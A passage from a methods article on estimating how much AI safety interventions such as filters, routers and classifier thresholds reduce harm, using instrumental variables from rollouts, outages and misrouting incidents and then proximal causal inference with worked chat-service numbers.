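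In the chat example with 100,000 conversations, a candidate effect of zero leaves a difference of −0.36 points, about four standard errors, so the test rejects it. A candidate of −1.4 leaves +0.14 points, about 1.6 standard errors, so it stays in the interval. The full interval runs from about −1.5 to −0.5, the same as the conventional one, because this first stage is very strong. When the analyst cannot distinguish the first stage from zero, the interval is unbounded, which correctly reflects how little the analyst has learned. Analysts with one instrument have no good reason to omit Anderson-Rubin intervals, yet fewer than 3% of the specifications that Lee and colleagues examined reported them.

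For rare harms in large logs, the false precision that worries economists is probably a minor danger. Lee and colleagues show that the ordinary test is also valid, whatever F is, if the correlation between the unexplained parts of outcome and treatment is between -0.565 and 0.565. In the chat example this correlation is about 0.05, because chance largely determines whether a conversation turns harmful, even given the user's intent. The greater danger is that the study has almost no chance of detecting the effect.

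### How much data an instrument needs

The analyst has to detect the change in harm between the two settings, which is the complier effect multiplied by the first stage. For an 80% chance of detecting it with a 5% test, the number of conversations needed on each setting is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₁ and p₀ are the harm rates with the instrument on and off. With rates of 1.80% and 2.16%, n is about 23,500. If every conversation complied with the default, the rates would be 1.4% and 2.8%, and about 1,600 per setting would do.

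Halving the first stage quadruples the required sample size, because n is inversely proportional to the square of the difference in harm. If the default moved uptake by only 5 points, with the same complier effect of −1.0 and an overall harm rate still near 2%, harm would change by 0.05 points and n would be about 1.2 million on each setting.

A high F statistic does not mean that a study can detect an effect on harm. With 23,500 conversations per setting and a default that raises uptake from 35% to 40%, F is about 126, above the strict threshold of 104.7. Yet the chance of detecting the effect on harm is about 7%, barely above the 5% false alarm rate. A developer should calculate power from the expected change in harm before starting, rather than rely on F.

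These counts assume that conversations are independent. Twenty conversations with similar risks from one user carry less information than twenty from different users. The problem is worse when the instrument varies only by region or week, because the number of regions or weeks then limits the precision, however many conversations each contains.

A small first stage also magnifies the bias from any failure of exclusion. Suppose the default lowered harm by 0.05 points through some route other than the intervention, such as a notice that discourages users. The Wald ratio would be wrong by 0.14 points if the first stage were 0.36, and by a full point, as much as the complier effect, if the first stage were 0.05. A larger log would not reduce the error in either case.

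## Which features of a rollout could serve as instruments, and can the exclusion condition hold?

Ordinary operations can produce an instrument, though developers seldom plan one. A release may reach one country before another, or a filter may fail for an hour. Such events change who receives a safety intervention for reasons that may have little to do with the users.

Exclusion is usually the hardest condition to defend. Suppose that switching the instrument on changes harm by an amount γ through routes other than the intervention, and by the same amount for everyone. Write π for the first stage and τ for the complier effect. The total change in harm is then γ + πτ, and the Wald ratio is

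(γ + πτ) / π = τ + γ/π.

The bias is the direct effect, γ, divided by the first stage. In the chat service, suppose engineers bundled a small prompt change with the new default, and the prompt change lowers harm by 0.1 points whether or not a conversation receives the intervention. The difference in harm grows from −0.36 to −0.46 points, and the estimate moves from −1.0 to −1.28. If the default raised uptake by only 5 points, the same prompt change would move the estimate to −3.0, three times the true complier effect. In a sensitivity analysis, this formula gives how large γ would have to be to overturn a conclusion.

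Some side effects of an intervention don't violate the exclusion condition. If a filter slows replies and impatient users give up, the delay is part of the filter's effect, so the estimate should include its consequences. Exclusion fails if the instrument slows replies in conversations whose intervention status it doesn't change. This could happen if turning the filter on by default made a classifier run on every conversation, including those where the user had switched the filter off.

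### Randomised access with optional use

The most promising candidate for an instrument is a random number that determines who can use a feature, or who has it by default, while people remain free to choose otherwise. Companies often release features gradually by using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each account number into a practically random number, and enabling the feature for accounts whose result falls below a cutoff. If the log omits the assignments but keeps the account numbers, a developer who still has the rule can recompute the assignments.

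Unrecorded choices do less damage when a random number determines which accounts get the feature. Even if an engineer exempted some large customers or withdrew the feature from accounts that complained, the analyst can still compare accounts by their original random number, as long as all of these accounts stay in the comparison. Reusing the same hash for two rollouts is more serious, because the same accounts then receive both changes and the exclusion condition fails.

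*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 randomly chosen agents out of 5,940 recent hires in customer service. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, which agents could send unchanged, edit or ignore. They used it in 21.5% of chats. Agents with lower past ratings used it more, so comparing chats with and without it would have mixed the tool's effect with the agent's skill.

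Access to the assistant lowered the share of dissatisfied customers by 1.2 percentage points, from a base of 35%, and raised use of the assistant by 22.8 points. The instrumental variable estimate is that using the assistant in every chat rather than none lowers the dissatisfied share by 5.4 points (standard error 2.1). Access also cut the time agents took to identify the problem by about 8%, which implies a cut of about 32% from using the assistant in every chat.

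Randomisation ensures independence in this experiment. Relevance and monotonicity also hold, because agents in the control group could not use the assistant. Exclusion is debatable, because an agent could read a suggestion, learn from it and then write a different reply, which the data would count as not using the assistant.

Ni and colleagues checked for such a route by examining agents who had access but never used it. If access matters only through use, it should have had no effect on these agents. Their dissatisfaction rate fell by 1.1 points, with a standard error of 0.8. Ni and colleagues treat the lack of statistical significance as support for exclusion, but 1.1 points is nearly the whole effect of access. If access had that direct effect on everyone, use would account for only 0.1 points, and its estimated effect would shrink from 5.4 points to about 0.4.

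The same check is much more reassuring for speed. Among agents who never used the assistant, the time to identify a problem rose by 1%, with a standard error of 1.9%. Even at the least favourable end of the 95% interval, about two-thirds of the estimated effect of use would remain. For both outcomes, the check is limited because these agents chose not to use the tool, and we can't identify the control agents who would have made the same choice.

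The estimates for different kinds of agent need more caution. Ni and colleagues sorted agents into fifths by their ratings in the preceding month, and found large gains from the assistant in the lowest fifth and losses in the highest. Agents tend to improve after an unusually bad month anyway, and a comparison with equally low-rated control agents should have subtracted this rebound. But the estimated gain from access in the lowest fifth was 0.81 stars out of five, almost the same as the raw improvement of 0.80 stars among agents with access, so the estimate probably still includes some of the rebound.

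### Spillover and users who leave

Alibaba randomised agents rather than chats. An agent handled about 2.7 chats at a time and could use time saved in one chat on another. If Alibaba had randomised chats, a chat without the assistant might therefore still have benefited from it.

Conversations by the same user also affect each other. In the chat service, turning the default on in half of the 100,000 conversations prevents 180 harmful outputs. Suppose 60 of the users concerned get the harmful output anyway in another conversation, where the default is off. The harm rate with the default off rises from 2.16% to 2.28%, and the Wald ratio goes from −1.0 to −1.33. But the intervention has prevented a net total of only 120 harmful outputs, an effect of −0.67. The estimate is twice the net effect because the 60 outputs count both as harm prevented and as extra harm in the comparison group.

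Setting the default once per user solves this problem as long as each person has one account. It doesn't help if users share ways around the filter. The developer would then have to randomise whole organisations or communities, which leaves fewer independent units.

Users can also take their requests to a different service. If one in ten risky conversations moved elsewhere when the default was on, the harm rate among the remaining conversations would fall to 1.71%, and the estimate would be about −1.26, even though none of those conversations had become safer. Analysts can keep the two groups comparable by measuring harm per assigned account, including inactive accounts, but this still counts a departure as harm prevented. Only data from outside the service could show whether the harm had moved elsewhere.

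### Staged release by region or date

During a release staged by region, some users have an intervention and others do not. Region then serves as the instrument, since living in the first region raises a user's chance of receiving the intervention.

Independence is doubtful because developers choose the order of the rollout. They may begin where abuse is worst or where a regulator has complained, and the release log may contain only the date. Regions also differ in languages, customers and uses of the service. Suppose the chat service turned the intervention on by default in one region, where 27% of conversations were risky, and left it off by default in another, where 20% were. If uptake at each level of intent were the same as before, the harm rates would be 2.17% and 2.16%. The estimated effect would be about zero, although the intervention halves harm in both regions.

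An analyst can remove stable differences between regions by subtracting each region's earlier harm rate and comparing the changes, a method called difference-in-differences. This method assumes that harm would have changed by the same amount in both regions without the release, which is unlikely if the developer chose the first region because harm was rising there. Users who connect through another country can weaken the first stage, and those who do so to avoid a filter are probably not typical.

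Dates are also a problem as instruments because developers often ship several changes together. OpenAI announced a new routing rule on the day it began to release its retrained model in October 2025, and Anthropic's postmortem of April 2026 describes three changes with overlapping schedules. Even when a filter ships alone, a blog post may announce it, and some users will change their behaviour before they encounter it. A release that follows an incident is also hard to judge, because the period before it was unusually bad.

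A developer could fix most of this by randomizing the order in which regions receive the release. With 40 regions, the analyst would then have a valid instrument but only 40 independent units. Without randomization, an abrupt change in uptake on different dates in many regions is more credible than a single launch, because a coincidental change would have to follow the same schedule to be mistaken for its effect.

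### Classifier thresholds

Many moderation systems give each item a risk score and act when the score exceeds a cutoff. A conversation with a score of 0.81 might go to a safer model while one with 0.79 does not, although the two hardly differ. Comparing cases on either side of a cutoff is called a regression discontinuity design. It is "fuzzy" if crossing the cutoff raises the probability of the intervention without making it certain. The effect at the cutoff is

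(mean harm just above − mean harm just below) / (share treated just above − share treated just below),

which is the Wald ratio within a narrow band of scores.

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, applied this design to 412 million Facebook comments that US adults posted in the summer of 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one cutoff. It deleted those above a higher cutoff and warned the people who had posted them. The design is fuzzy because a comment below a cutoff could still be removed if a user reported it, and other systems could leave up a comment above it.

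For each user, the researchers took the first comment with a score within 0.05 of a cutoff, giving more weight to comments closer to the cutoff. They counted how many of the user's later comments Facebook hid or deleted. Among users with no recent violation, deletion lowered this number by 0.117 over the next seven days (95% interval 0.084 to 0.151), about half the average of 0.23 for users just below the cutoff. Hiding a comment had no detectable effect.

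Deletion also led these users to post about 4.6 fewer comments in the week, compared with an average of 13 just below the cutoff. This fall of about 35% is smaller than the fall in moderated comments, so they probably also broke the rules less often per comment. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the effect on posting fades while the effect on rule-breaking lasts. The evidence that the effect on posting fades is the weaker of the two. Over 28 days, the interval for the change in the number of comments runs from 10 fewer to 6 more, which is too wide to show whether posting had recovered.

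These figures measure the effect of deleting a comment compared with hiding it, because comments just below the deletion cutoff were already above the hiding cutoff. They also include the effects of the warning and, for repeat offenders, the one-day suspension that came with deletion. The same issue arises with a safety router if crossing its cutoff changes the model, shows a crisis message and alerts a reviewer. The estimate is then valid for the combined effect of all three, and exclusion fails only if the analyst attributes that effect to the change of model alone.

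The score measures the content itself, so it is a valid instrument only near the cutoff. A comment scoring 0.95 is more likely to be a threat than one scoring 0.30, and its author is more likely to post another. Over the whole range, the score therefore shares causes with later harm. In a narrow band around the cutoff, these risks are nearly the same for all comments, but the probability of intervention still jumps. A wider band makes the estimate more precise by including more comments, but it also adds bias because their risks differ more.

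The estimate may not hold at other scores. Suppose half of the conversations at the chat service's cutoff are risky, and crossing the cutoff raises uptake equally for risky and ordinary ones. The effect would then be −2.75 points at the cutoff, about −4.8 at scores where 95% of conversations are risky, and about −0.6 where only 2% are. The design would therefore be good for estimating the effect of moving the cutoff slightly, but poor for estimating the effect of switching the router off or extending it to everyone.

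Some failures can be detected in the data. If users could adjust their messages to stay below the cutoff, scores would bunch there. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found no bunching and no jump in users' behaviour before the intervention, and their results were similar with slightly wider or narrower bands. Bunching is a greater risk in a chat service because a determined user can reword a request until it passes. Messages just below the cutoff then come disproportionately from determined users. Using only each user's first message near the cutoff, as the Facebook study did with comments, reduces the problem.

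An unrecorded developer choice can also ruin the design. If engineers moved the cutoff after an incident, the same score led to different treatment in different weeks. The log must hold the score that the system used at the time, because rescoring with a newer classifier would put many messages on the other side of the cutoff.

The Facebook results also show spillover between people. In threads with up to 20 comments, deleting one comment led Facebook to hide or delete 0.95 fewer later comments, or 0.88 fewer when the researchers counted only other people's comments. An analyst who used the rest of the thread as an untreated comparison group would therefore underestimate the effect.

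### Outages and rate-limit fallbacks

An outage can remove access to a system for reasons unrelated to any one user. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) used ChatGPT outages to study learning among 113 students in two graduate programming courses at a Dutch university. The students did unsupervised weekly coding exercises in spring 2023. The researchers used OpenAI's status page to calculate how much of the time each student spent on each question overlapped with an outage, for 6,594 student-question pairs.

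The study had no record of who used ChatGPT, so the researchers inferred use from the similarity between a student's code and the closest of 50 solutions that ChatGPT produced for the same question. In an ordinary regression with controls, submitting code identical to ChatGPT's raised the grade on that question by 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, and lowered grades on later questions by 0.02. With outages as instruments, the effect on later grades was −0.06 (standard error 0.02). The effect on the current question was −0.35 (standard error 0.56), too imprecise to be useful.

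The loss on later questions is plausible, but its size is less certain than the standard error implies, because the instruments are weak. The first-stage regressions have F statistics of 13.9 and 5.6, and the p-values for the outage variables themselves, 0.005 and 0.002, correspond to F values of only about 8 and 10.

Independence is also in doubt because students who work slowly encounter more outages. Lehmann and colleagues control for the time taken, but an outage can make a student take longer, so the instrument partly determines this control. The average question overlapped with 15 minutes of outage, with a standard deviation of 96 minutes. Much of the variation probably comes from a few very long sessions, in which slow work and outages are hardest to separate.

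Exclusion could fail because a student who cannot reach ChatGPT may ask a classmate, use another AI tool or put the work off until the next day. The regression includes similarity to classmates' code, which accounts for asking a classmate but not for the other two responses.

An outage is useful for studying a safety filter when it disables the filter but leaves the model running. Some services are built to keep running when a component fails, so conversations go unfiltered until the filter is restored. But heavy traffic may have caused the failure, and it may also slow the model and bring in a different mix of users. Engineers may respond by limiting requests or temporarily switching to a stricter prompt. If they left no record of this, the log would show that the filter was off but not what replaced it. A short failure with a known technical cause, compared with the minutes just before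 and after it, is therefore better evidence than a long one.

Rate limits create smaller interruptions, since a gateway may send a request to a different model when the first has reached its limit. A tutorial on freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, proposes using these fallbacks as an instrument for the effect of a premium model on task completion. It tests this on synthetic data for 50,000 users, in which the premium model raises completion by 6 percentage points. Ordinary regression underestimates the effect at 3.3 points because harder tasks go to the premium model, while two-stage least squares gives 6.0 (interval 2.5 to 9.7).

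The simulation assigns the fallback at random to 15% of requests, so it demonstrates the arithmetic but provides no evidence about real rate limits. The tutorial lists ways the conditions could fail in practice. Requests hit limits at busy times, when users may be running harder jobs. Longer requests may also be more likely to hit them, and frustrated users may give up or retry. A retry that reaches the premium model is a particular problem because one task then has both treatments. Many services also set limits per account, which makes a fallback a sign of heavy use.

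The tutorial also misidentifies the compliers as the 15.2% of requests that experienced a fallback. Compliers are the requests that would go to the premium model without a fallback and to the cheaper one with it, whether or not a fallback occurred. The first-stage estimate of 0.319 implies that compliers make up about 32% of all requests. Most requests that experienced a fallback would have gone to the cheaper model anyway, so they are not compliers.

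The mistake affects the tutorial's advice. The tutorial compares the supposed compliers with everyone else, finds nearly identical average confidence scores, and suggests that the complier effect is then often close to the average effect. But random assignment alone makes those two groups alike. The real compliers had lower scores, because the simulated router favours the premium model when confidence is low. The complier effect equals the average effect in this dataset only because its author gave every request the same effect. With real data, the same check could lead a developer to apply an estimate for difficult requests to all requests.

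### Anthropic's misrouting bug

Accidental misrouting looks like a promising instrument because no one chose the affected requests. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that from 5 August 2025, some Claude Sonnet 4 requests went to servers configured for a forthcoming version with a much longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Routing was "sticky", so a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

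The misrouting can serve as an instrument only if it changes which safety interventions a request receives. Anthropic reports no difference in safety filters between the two kinds of server, but if a filter ran only on the ordinary servers, a misrouted request would bypass it.

Relevance would depend on whether the log recorded the server for each request. If it did, misrouting would switch the filter off almost completely, and the first stage would be close to 1 in size. A million requests at the initial rate would include 8,000 misrouted ones. With a harm rate near 2%, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.16 points if the requests were independent, small enough to detect an effect of one point. If the log did not record the server, the analyst could only compare periods with more and less misrouting. The first stage would then be at most 0.16, in the worst hour, and only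 0.008 in the early weeks. By the bias formula, a direct effect of 0.1 points would shift the estimate by about 0.6 points in that hour and by 12.5 points in those weeks.

Independence is plausible for a single request, since load balancing normally has little to do with what a user asks. Independence would fail if longer requests were more likely to reach the long-context servers. The rate also differed by platform, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Businesses use Claude through both cloud services, but the two have different customers, so the analyst should compare requests within the same platform and hour.

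Independence fails if the analyst compares users who were ever misrouted with users who never were, because heavy users had more chances to be misrouted. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, far above the share of all requests that were misrouted. At a rate of 0.8% per session, someone with 10 independent sessions has an 8% chance of at least one error, and someone with 100 has a 55% chance. Because routing is sticky, later messages are not independent draws. The best unit is the first request of a session, with harm measured over the whole session and standard errors that allow for repeated sessions by one user.

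Monotonicity probably holds, because the reported error sent requests in one direction only. The exclusion condition almost certainly fails, because the wrong servers gave worse answers, and worse answers can change harm even when no filter is involved. The model may give less usable help with a dangerous request, or it may miss a warning sign in a user's message. Users who get a poor answer may also retry or leave.

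Two other bugs affected Sonnet 4 while requests were being misrouted. One corrupted output from 25 August to 2 September, and Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the other as running from 26 August to 5 September. The corruption came from servers using one type of chip, so it would add to the bias if the long-context servers had a different mix of hardware. The period from 5 to 24 August avoids both bugs, but misrouting was much rarer then.

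This incident is more useful if we treat the wrong server as the intervention. With the server recorded, we could estimate how its whole configuration affects harm within each platform and hour, without needing the exclusion condition. But that estimate would be about server faults and would reveal little about a filter.

Misroutings that satisfy exclusion may well exist, but developers are less likely to find them. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in systems that serve language models, argues that silent failures are under-reported because standard monitoring does not detect them. It classifies only a handful of cases, so it cannot show how common such failures are, but the argument fits Anthropic's experience, in which evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting. A misrouting that changed only a safety filter would be an excellent instrument, but most users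 would never notice it. The incidents that become public are mostly those that made answers visibly worse, and that change in quality violates exclusion.

### Staff who approve releases

Courts and welfare offices often assign cases to officials more or less at random, and some officials are stricter than others, so researchers can use an official's general strictness as an instrument for the decision. A developer might compare releases or restrictions that went to a lenient approver with those that went to a strict one.

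There are too few model releases for reviewer assignment to be a strong instrument. Suppose two people each review 20 releases a year, and one approves 80% and the other 60%. The first-stage difference is 20 percentage points with a standard error of about 14, so the F-statistic is about 2, however many conversations each release covers.

Staff assignments are seldom random either. A manager may give the riskiest releases to the most experienced reviewer and record only the reviewer's name. A strict reviewer may also approve a release on condition that engineers add monitoring or reword the system prompt, which affects harm by another route. Monotonicity fails if one reviewer worries about self-harm and another about cyberattacks, much as in Imbens and Angrist's example of two officials.

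The strictness of reviewers who decide on individual accounts is a better instrument. A large service may have dozens of reviewers handling thousands of flagged accounts from a shared queue. If the queue assigns cases in order of arrival, reviewers on the same shift should receive similar cases. The analyst would measure each reviewer's strictness from their other cases, so that a case's outcome does not affect the instrument used for it. The estimate would cover only accounts on which reviewers might disagree.

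### A judgement on each candidate

| Candidate | Main threat | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised access with optional use | Access has its own effect, or users carry behaviour from one conversation to another | The best choice, with assignment by user and nothing else bundled with access |
| Staged release by region | The developer chose the order, and regions differ | Weak with one or two regions; usable if many regions received the release in random order |
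| Staged release by date | Other changes and news arrive at the same time | Poor alone; supporting evidence if uptake changes abruptly on many separate dates |
| Classifier threshold | Retries, unrecorded changes of cutoff, several actions at one cutoff | Good for small changes to the cutoff, if the log holds the original score |
| Outage of a safety filter | Heavy traffic, emergency measures, users who leave | Useful when brief, well documented and confined to the filter |
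| Rate-limit fallback | Busy periods, heavy users and retries | Doubtful unless the limit applies across all users and the analyst compares requests moments apart |
| Accidental misrouting | The wrong server changes more than the intervention | Usually fails exclusion; better for measuring the effect of the fault itself |
| Staff who approve releases | Few decisions, non-random assignment, extra conditions | Not workable for releases; possible for account reviews from a shared queue |

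## How can proxy variables stand in for an unrecorded cause?

Many rollouts have no convincing instrument. But the hidden confounder, a user's intent, influences more than the choice of model and the chance of harm, so the log may contain other variables that reflect it. Proximal causal inference uses two such variables, called proxies, to recover the average effect that adjusting for the confounder itself would have given. It doesn't need random variation in who received the intervention, but each proxy has to meet strict conditions.

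The method grew out of negative controls, which epidemiologists use to detect bias. A negative control outcome has the same hidden causes as the outcome of interest, but the treatment cannot affect it. *A Confounding Bridge Approach for Double Negative Control Inference on Causal Effects* (Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2018) describes two cases. In the days after a 1981 earthquake in Athens, deaths from heart disease rose. Cancer deaths, which stress is unlikely to cause so quickly, did not rise. This makes it more credible that stress caused the extra heart deaths. In rural southern India, children had slightly more diarrhoea where the water contained more *E. coli*. But they also had more coughs and congestion, which the bacteria are unlikely to cause, so confounding probably explains at least part of the link with diarrhoea.

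A negative control exposure is related to the treatment or its hidden causes but cannot affect the outcome. Researchers who study smoking in pregnancy use the father's smoking as a negative control. If it predicted birthweight as well as the mother's smoking did, something else about the family would probably explain both associations.

*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes detecting bias from correcting it. Detection is unreliable because measurement error or missing data can produce a spurious association with a control, and two opposing biases can cancel and hide the confounding, as the article *Negative controls* warns. Correction is harder. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen give a simple linear model in which one negative control outcome is not enough to determine even the sign of the effect, however much data there is.

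### Why adjusting for noisy proxies leaves bias

The chat service's weaker classifier flag is a proxy for risky intent. It fires on 60% of risky conversations and 10% of ordinary ones. But adjusting for it gave an estimated effect of only −0.09 percentage points instead of −1.4. Even among flagged conversations, 78% of those with the intervention are risky, compared with 39% of those without it.

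A second proxy helps, but a large bias remains. Suppose the log also holds a variable that equals 1 in 70% of risky conversations and 20% of ordinary ones, and that its errors are unrelated to the flag's. Comparing only conversations that match on both variables gives an estimate of −0.31 points, which still misses more than three-quarters of the effect.

The analyst can correct for the proxy's error rates, but only by getting them from an outside source. Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) proved in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* that with two suitable proxies, the analyst doesn't need to know the error rates. The same two variables that give −0.31 as ordinary covariates can give exactly −1.4 when used in different roles.

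### The two roles

Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues (2020) describe the proxies' roles in general terms in *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning*. The treatment-side proxy V may be related to assignment, or even influence it, but does not affect harm. The outcome-side proxy W may be related to harm, or influence it, but neither affects the intervention nor is affected by it.

*Identifying Interventional Joint Distributions via Extended Bridge Functions* (Schott, 2026) illustrates the roles with flu vaccination and hospital stays for respiratory disease. The hidden confounder is health awareness, since careful people get vaccinated and also avoid infection in other ways. The number of cancer screenings can serve as V because careful people attend more of them and screening doesn't prevent flu. Traumatic injuries can serve as W because careful people have fewer of them and flu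 vaccination doesn't prevent injuries.

The formal conditions, leaving out recorded covariates, are these:

- Hidden exchangeability: among conversations with the same U, assignment is unrelated to the potential outcomes Y(0) and Y(1).
- Treatment-side proxy: among conversations with the same U and the same D, V is unrelated to Y.
- Outcome-side proxy: among conversations with the same U, W is unrelated to both D and V.
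- Positivity: at every level of U, some conversations receive the intervention and some do not.
- Completeness: the proxies vary enough to reflect every relevant variation in U.

When all the variables have a few categories, completeness requires V and W to each have at least as many categories as U. If users have three relevant kinds of intent, two yes-or-no proxies are not enough. In general, completeness for V requires that, in each treatment group, the only function of U that averages zero at every value of V is the zero function. This condition fails if some variation in U is unrelated to V.

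An analyst cannot test the first four conditions from the log alone, because they concern an unrecorded variable. Completeness is partly testable. With yes-or-no variables, the analyst can check that V and W are associated both with and without the intervention, but cannot tell from the log how many kinds of intent there are. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues argue that sorting variables into roles is easier to justify from knowledge of the subject than the usual assumption that the data include every confounder. This is probably true where someone understands how each variable came about, but much less so where an analyst picks proxies by their correlations.

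### The outcome bridge

The central device is a function h(W, d), called the outcome bridge. For each value d of the intervention, its average at each level of U equals the harm rate at that level:

E[h(W, d) | U] = E[Y | U, D=d].

If the analyst knew such a function, the rest would be easy. Averaging the right side over all conversations adjusts for U and gives E[Y(d)], the harm rate if every conversation had intervention status d. Averaging the left side gives the mean of h(W, d), which involves only W. The average effect is therefore

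E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[h(W, 1)] − E[h(W, 0)].

The difficulty is finding h, since its definition contains U. This is where V comes in. Take all the conversations with D=d and V=v, and average both sides of the definition over the levels of U found among them. The right side becomes the harm rate in that group, because V carries no further information about harm once U and D are fixed. The left side becomes the group's average of h(W, d), because neither V nor D carries further information about W once U is fixed. The result is

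E[Y | V=v, D=d] = E[h(W, d) | V=v, D=d],

and everything in this equation is in the log. Each value of V gives one equation, because the mix of intents differs between groups.

The analyst still has to show that the function found from the recorded equation also satisfies the original definition. The difference between the two sides of the definition depends only on U, and the recorded equation implies that this difference averages to zero at every value of V. By completeness, the difference must then be zero everywhere.

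Miao and colleagues were the first to prove this without assuming a particular statistical model. If W has more categories than U, many bridges may satisfy the equations, but all give the same average effect. In *Causal Inference Under Unmeasured Confounding With Negative Controls*, Kallus, Mao and colleagues (2021) later showed that completeness is unnecessary if the outcome bridge and a second bridge, described below, both exist.

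### The chat service with two proxies

Let W be the classifier flag and V the second variable. The log divides into four groups:

| Intervention | V | Conversations | Harmful | Harm rate | Share with W = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without | 1 | 15,400 | 532 | 3.455% | 23.64% |
| Without | 0 | 46,600 | 628 | 1.348% | 11.93% |
| With | 1 | 14,600 | 514 | 3.521% | 43.56% |
| With | 0 | 23,400 | 306 | 1.308% | 18.97% |

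Since W is either 0 or 1, the bridge is a straight line with an intercept and a slope. Without the intervention, moving from V = 0 to V = 1 raises the harm rate by 2.107 points and the share with W = 1 by 11.71 points. V affects neither of them, so both changes come from the larger share of risky conversations. The slope is their ratio:

2.107 / 0.1171 = 18 points of harm per unit of W.

The line must also match the harm rate in each group, so the intercept is 3.455 − 18 × 0.2364 = −0.8. With the intervention, the slope is 2.213 / 0.2459 = 9 and the intercept is −0.4. In percentage points, the two bridges are

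h(W, 0) = −0.8 + 18W and h(W, 1) = −0.4 + 9W.

W equals 1 in 20% of all conversations. The estimated harm rate is therefore −0.8 + 18 × 0.20 = 2.8% if no one received the intervention and −0.4 + 9 × 0.20 = 1.4% if everyone did. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, which matches the true average effect. With 100,000 conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.65 to −1.15.

The calculation doesn't use the error rates of V and W or the share of risky conversations, but we can check its result against the hidden harm rates. W equals 1 in 60% of risky conversations, so the first bridge averages −0.8 + 18 × 0.6 = 10% among them, which is their harm rate without the intervention. Among ordinary conversations it averages −0.8 + 18 × 0.1 = 1%, which also matches their harm rate without the intervention.

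Only the bridge's average over W describes the response to treatment, and its individual values are not harm rates. At W = 0 the bridges equal −0.8% and −0.4%, but a harm rate cannot be negative. A developer who read these values literally would also conclude that the intervention increases harm in unflagged conversations. *Decision-Aware Proximal Bridge Learning for Optimal Treatment Selection* (2026) makes the same distinction between the average and the individual values in general.

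The table also allows a simpler test of whether the intervention has any effect. If it had none, the four groups would differ in harm only because they contain different shares of risky conversations, and the share of conversations with W would vary with the share that are risky. Plotting each group's harm rate against its share with W would then give four points on one line. The points do not lie on one line, since the untreated group with V = 1 has much more harm than the treated group with V = 0 (3.455% against 1.308%) although W is only slightly more common in it. Miao and colleagues give a formal version of this test, which remains valid in some cases where V has too few categories to recover the size of the effect.

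The proxy estimate can be badly wrong if the proxies capture only part of the unrecorded cause. Suppose risky conversations come from two kinds of user. Careless users account for 15% of all conversations and determined users for 5%. Without the intervention, 4% of careless users' conversations and 28% of determined users' conversations contain harm, and the intervention halves both rates. It reaches 90% of careless users' conversations but only 10% of determined users'. Risky conversations as a whole have the same uptake and the same harm rate without the intervention as before, and the true effect is still −1.4 points. But if neither V nor W distinguishes careless from determined users, the proxy estimate is −4.3 points, because the method corrects for the difference between risky and ordinary conversations but not for the difference between the two kinds of user. With yes-or-no proxies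 the equations still have an exact solution, so the analyst would see no sign of the error in the calculation.

### The treatment bridge and double robustness

Cui, Pu and colleagues (2020), in *Semiparametric proximal causal inference*, developed a second route to the same effect. If U were in the log, an analyst could weight each conversation by the inverse of its probability of having the intervention status it had. These weights would give both groups the same mix of intents. The treatment bridge q(V, d) is a function of V that averages to the correct weight at each level of U:

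E[q(V, d) | U, D=d] = 1 / P(D=d | U).

The proxies now swap jobs. V supplies the weights, and W supplies the recorded equations for finding them:

E[q(V, d) | W, D=d] = 1 / P(D=d | W).

In the chat service, the solution gives each conversation with the intervention a weight of 0.286 if V = 1 and 4.095 if V = 0. Conversations that look risky get the smaller weight because risky conversations are over-represented among those with the intervention. The weighted number of harmful conversations is 514 × 0.286 + 306 × 4.095 = 1,400, or 1.4% of 100,000. Without the intervention, the weights are 4.476 and 0.667, and the weighted number is 2,800, or 2.8%. The effect is again −1.4 percentage points.

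Cui and colleagues combine the two bridges in one estimator:

E[ h(W, 1) − h(W, 0) + D × q(V, 1) × {Y − h(W, 1)} − (1 − D) × q(V, 0) × {Y − h(W, 0)} ].

The first two terms are the estimate from the outcome bridge, and the rest is a correction for errors in it. If h is right, the errors Y − h average to zero at every value of V, so the correction is zero even if q is wrong. If q is right, the correction removes any error that h introduces. If an analyst mistakenly used the plain harm rates among flagged and unflagged conversations as h, the first two terms would give −0.09, the ordinary adjusted estimate. With the correct weights, the correction would be −1.31 and the total −1.40.

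This property is called double robustness because the estimator is right if either bridge is right. When both are slightly wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors, which is usually much smaller than either error. But double robustness protects only against misspecifying the form of h or q. If the intervention affects W, or V affects harm, both bridges rest on the same false assumption and the combined estimator is wrong.

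### Proximal two-stage least squares

With many covariates or continuous proxies, the simplest estimator uses two ordinary regressions. The first predicts W from V, D and the covariates. The second regresses harm on D, the predicted W and the same covariates, and the coefficient on D is the estimated effect. Using W itself in the second regression would leave the estimate biased, because W is a noisy measure of intent. With the covariates held fixed, the predicted W changes with V and D only to the extent that average intent does. An analyst can run this in standard instrumental variable software by entering W as the endogenous variable, V as its instrument and D as a covariate. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues show that the first regression need not be a correct model of W, as long as the bridge is linear.

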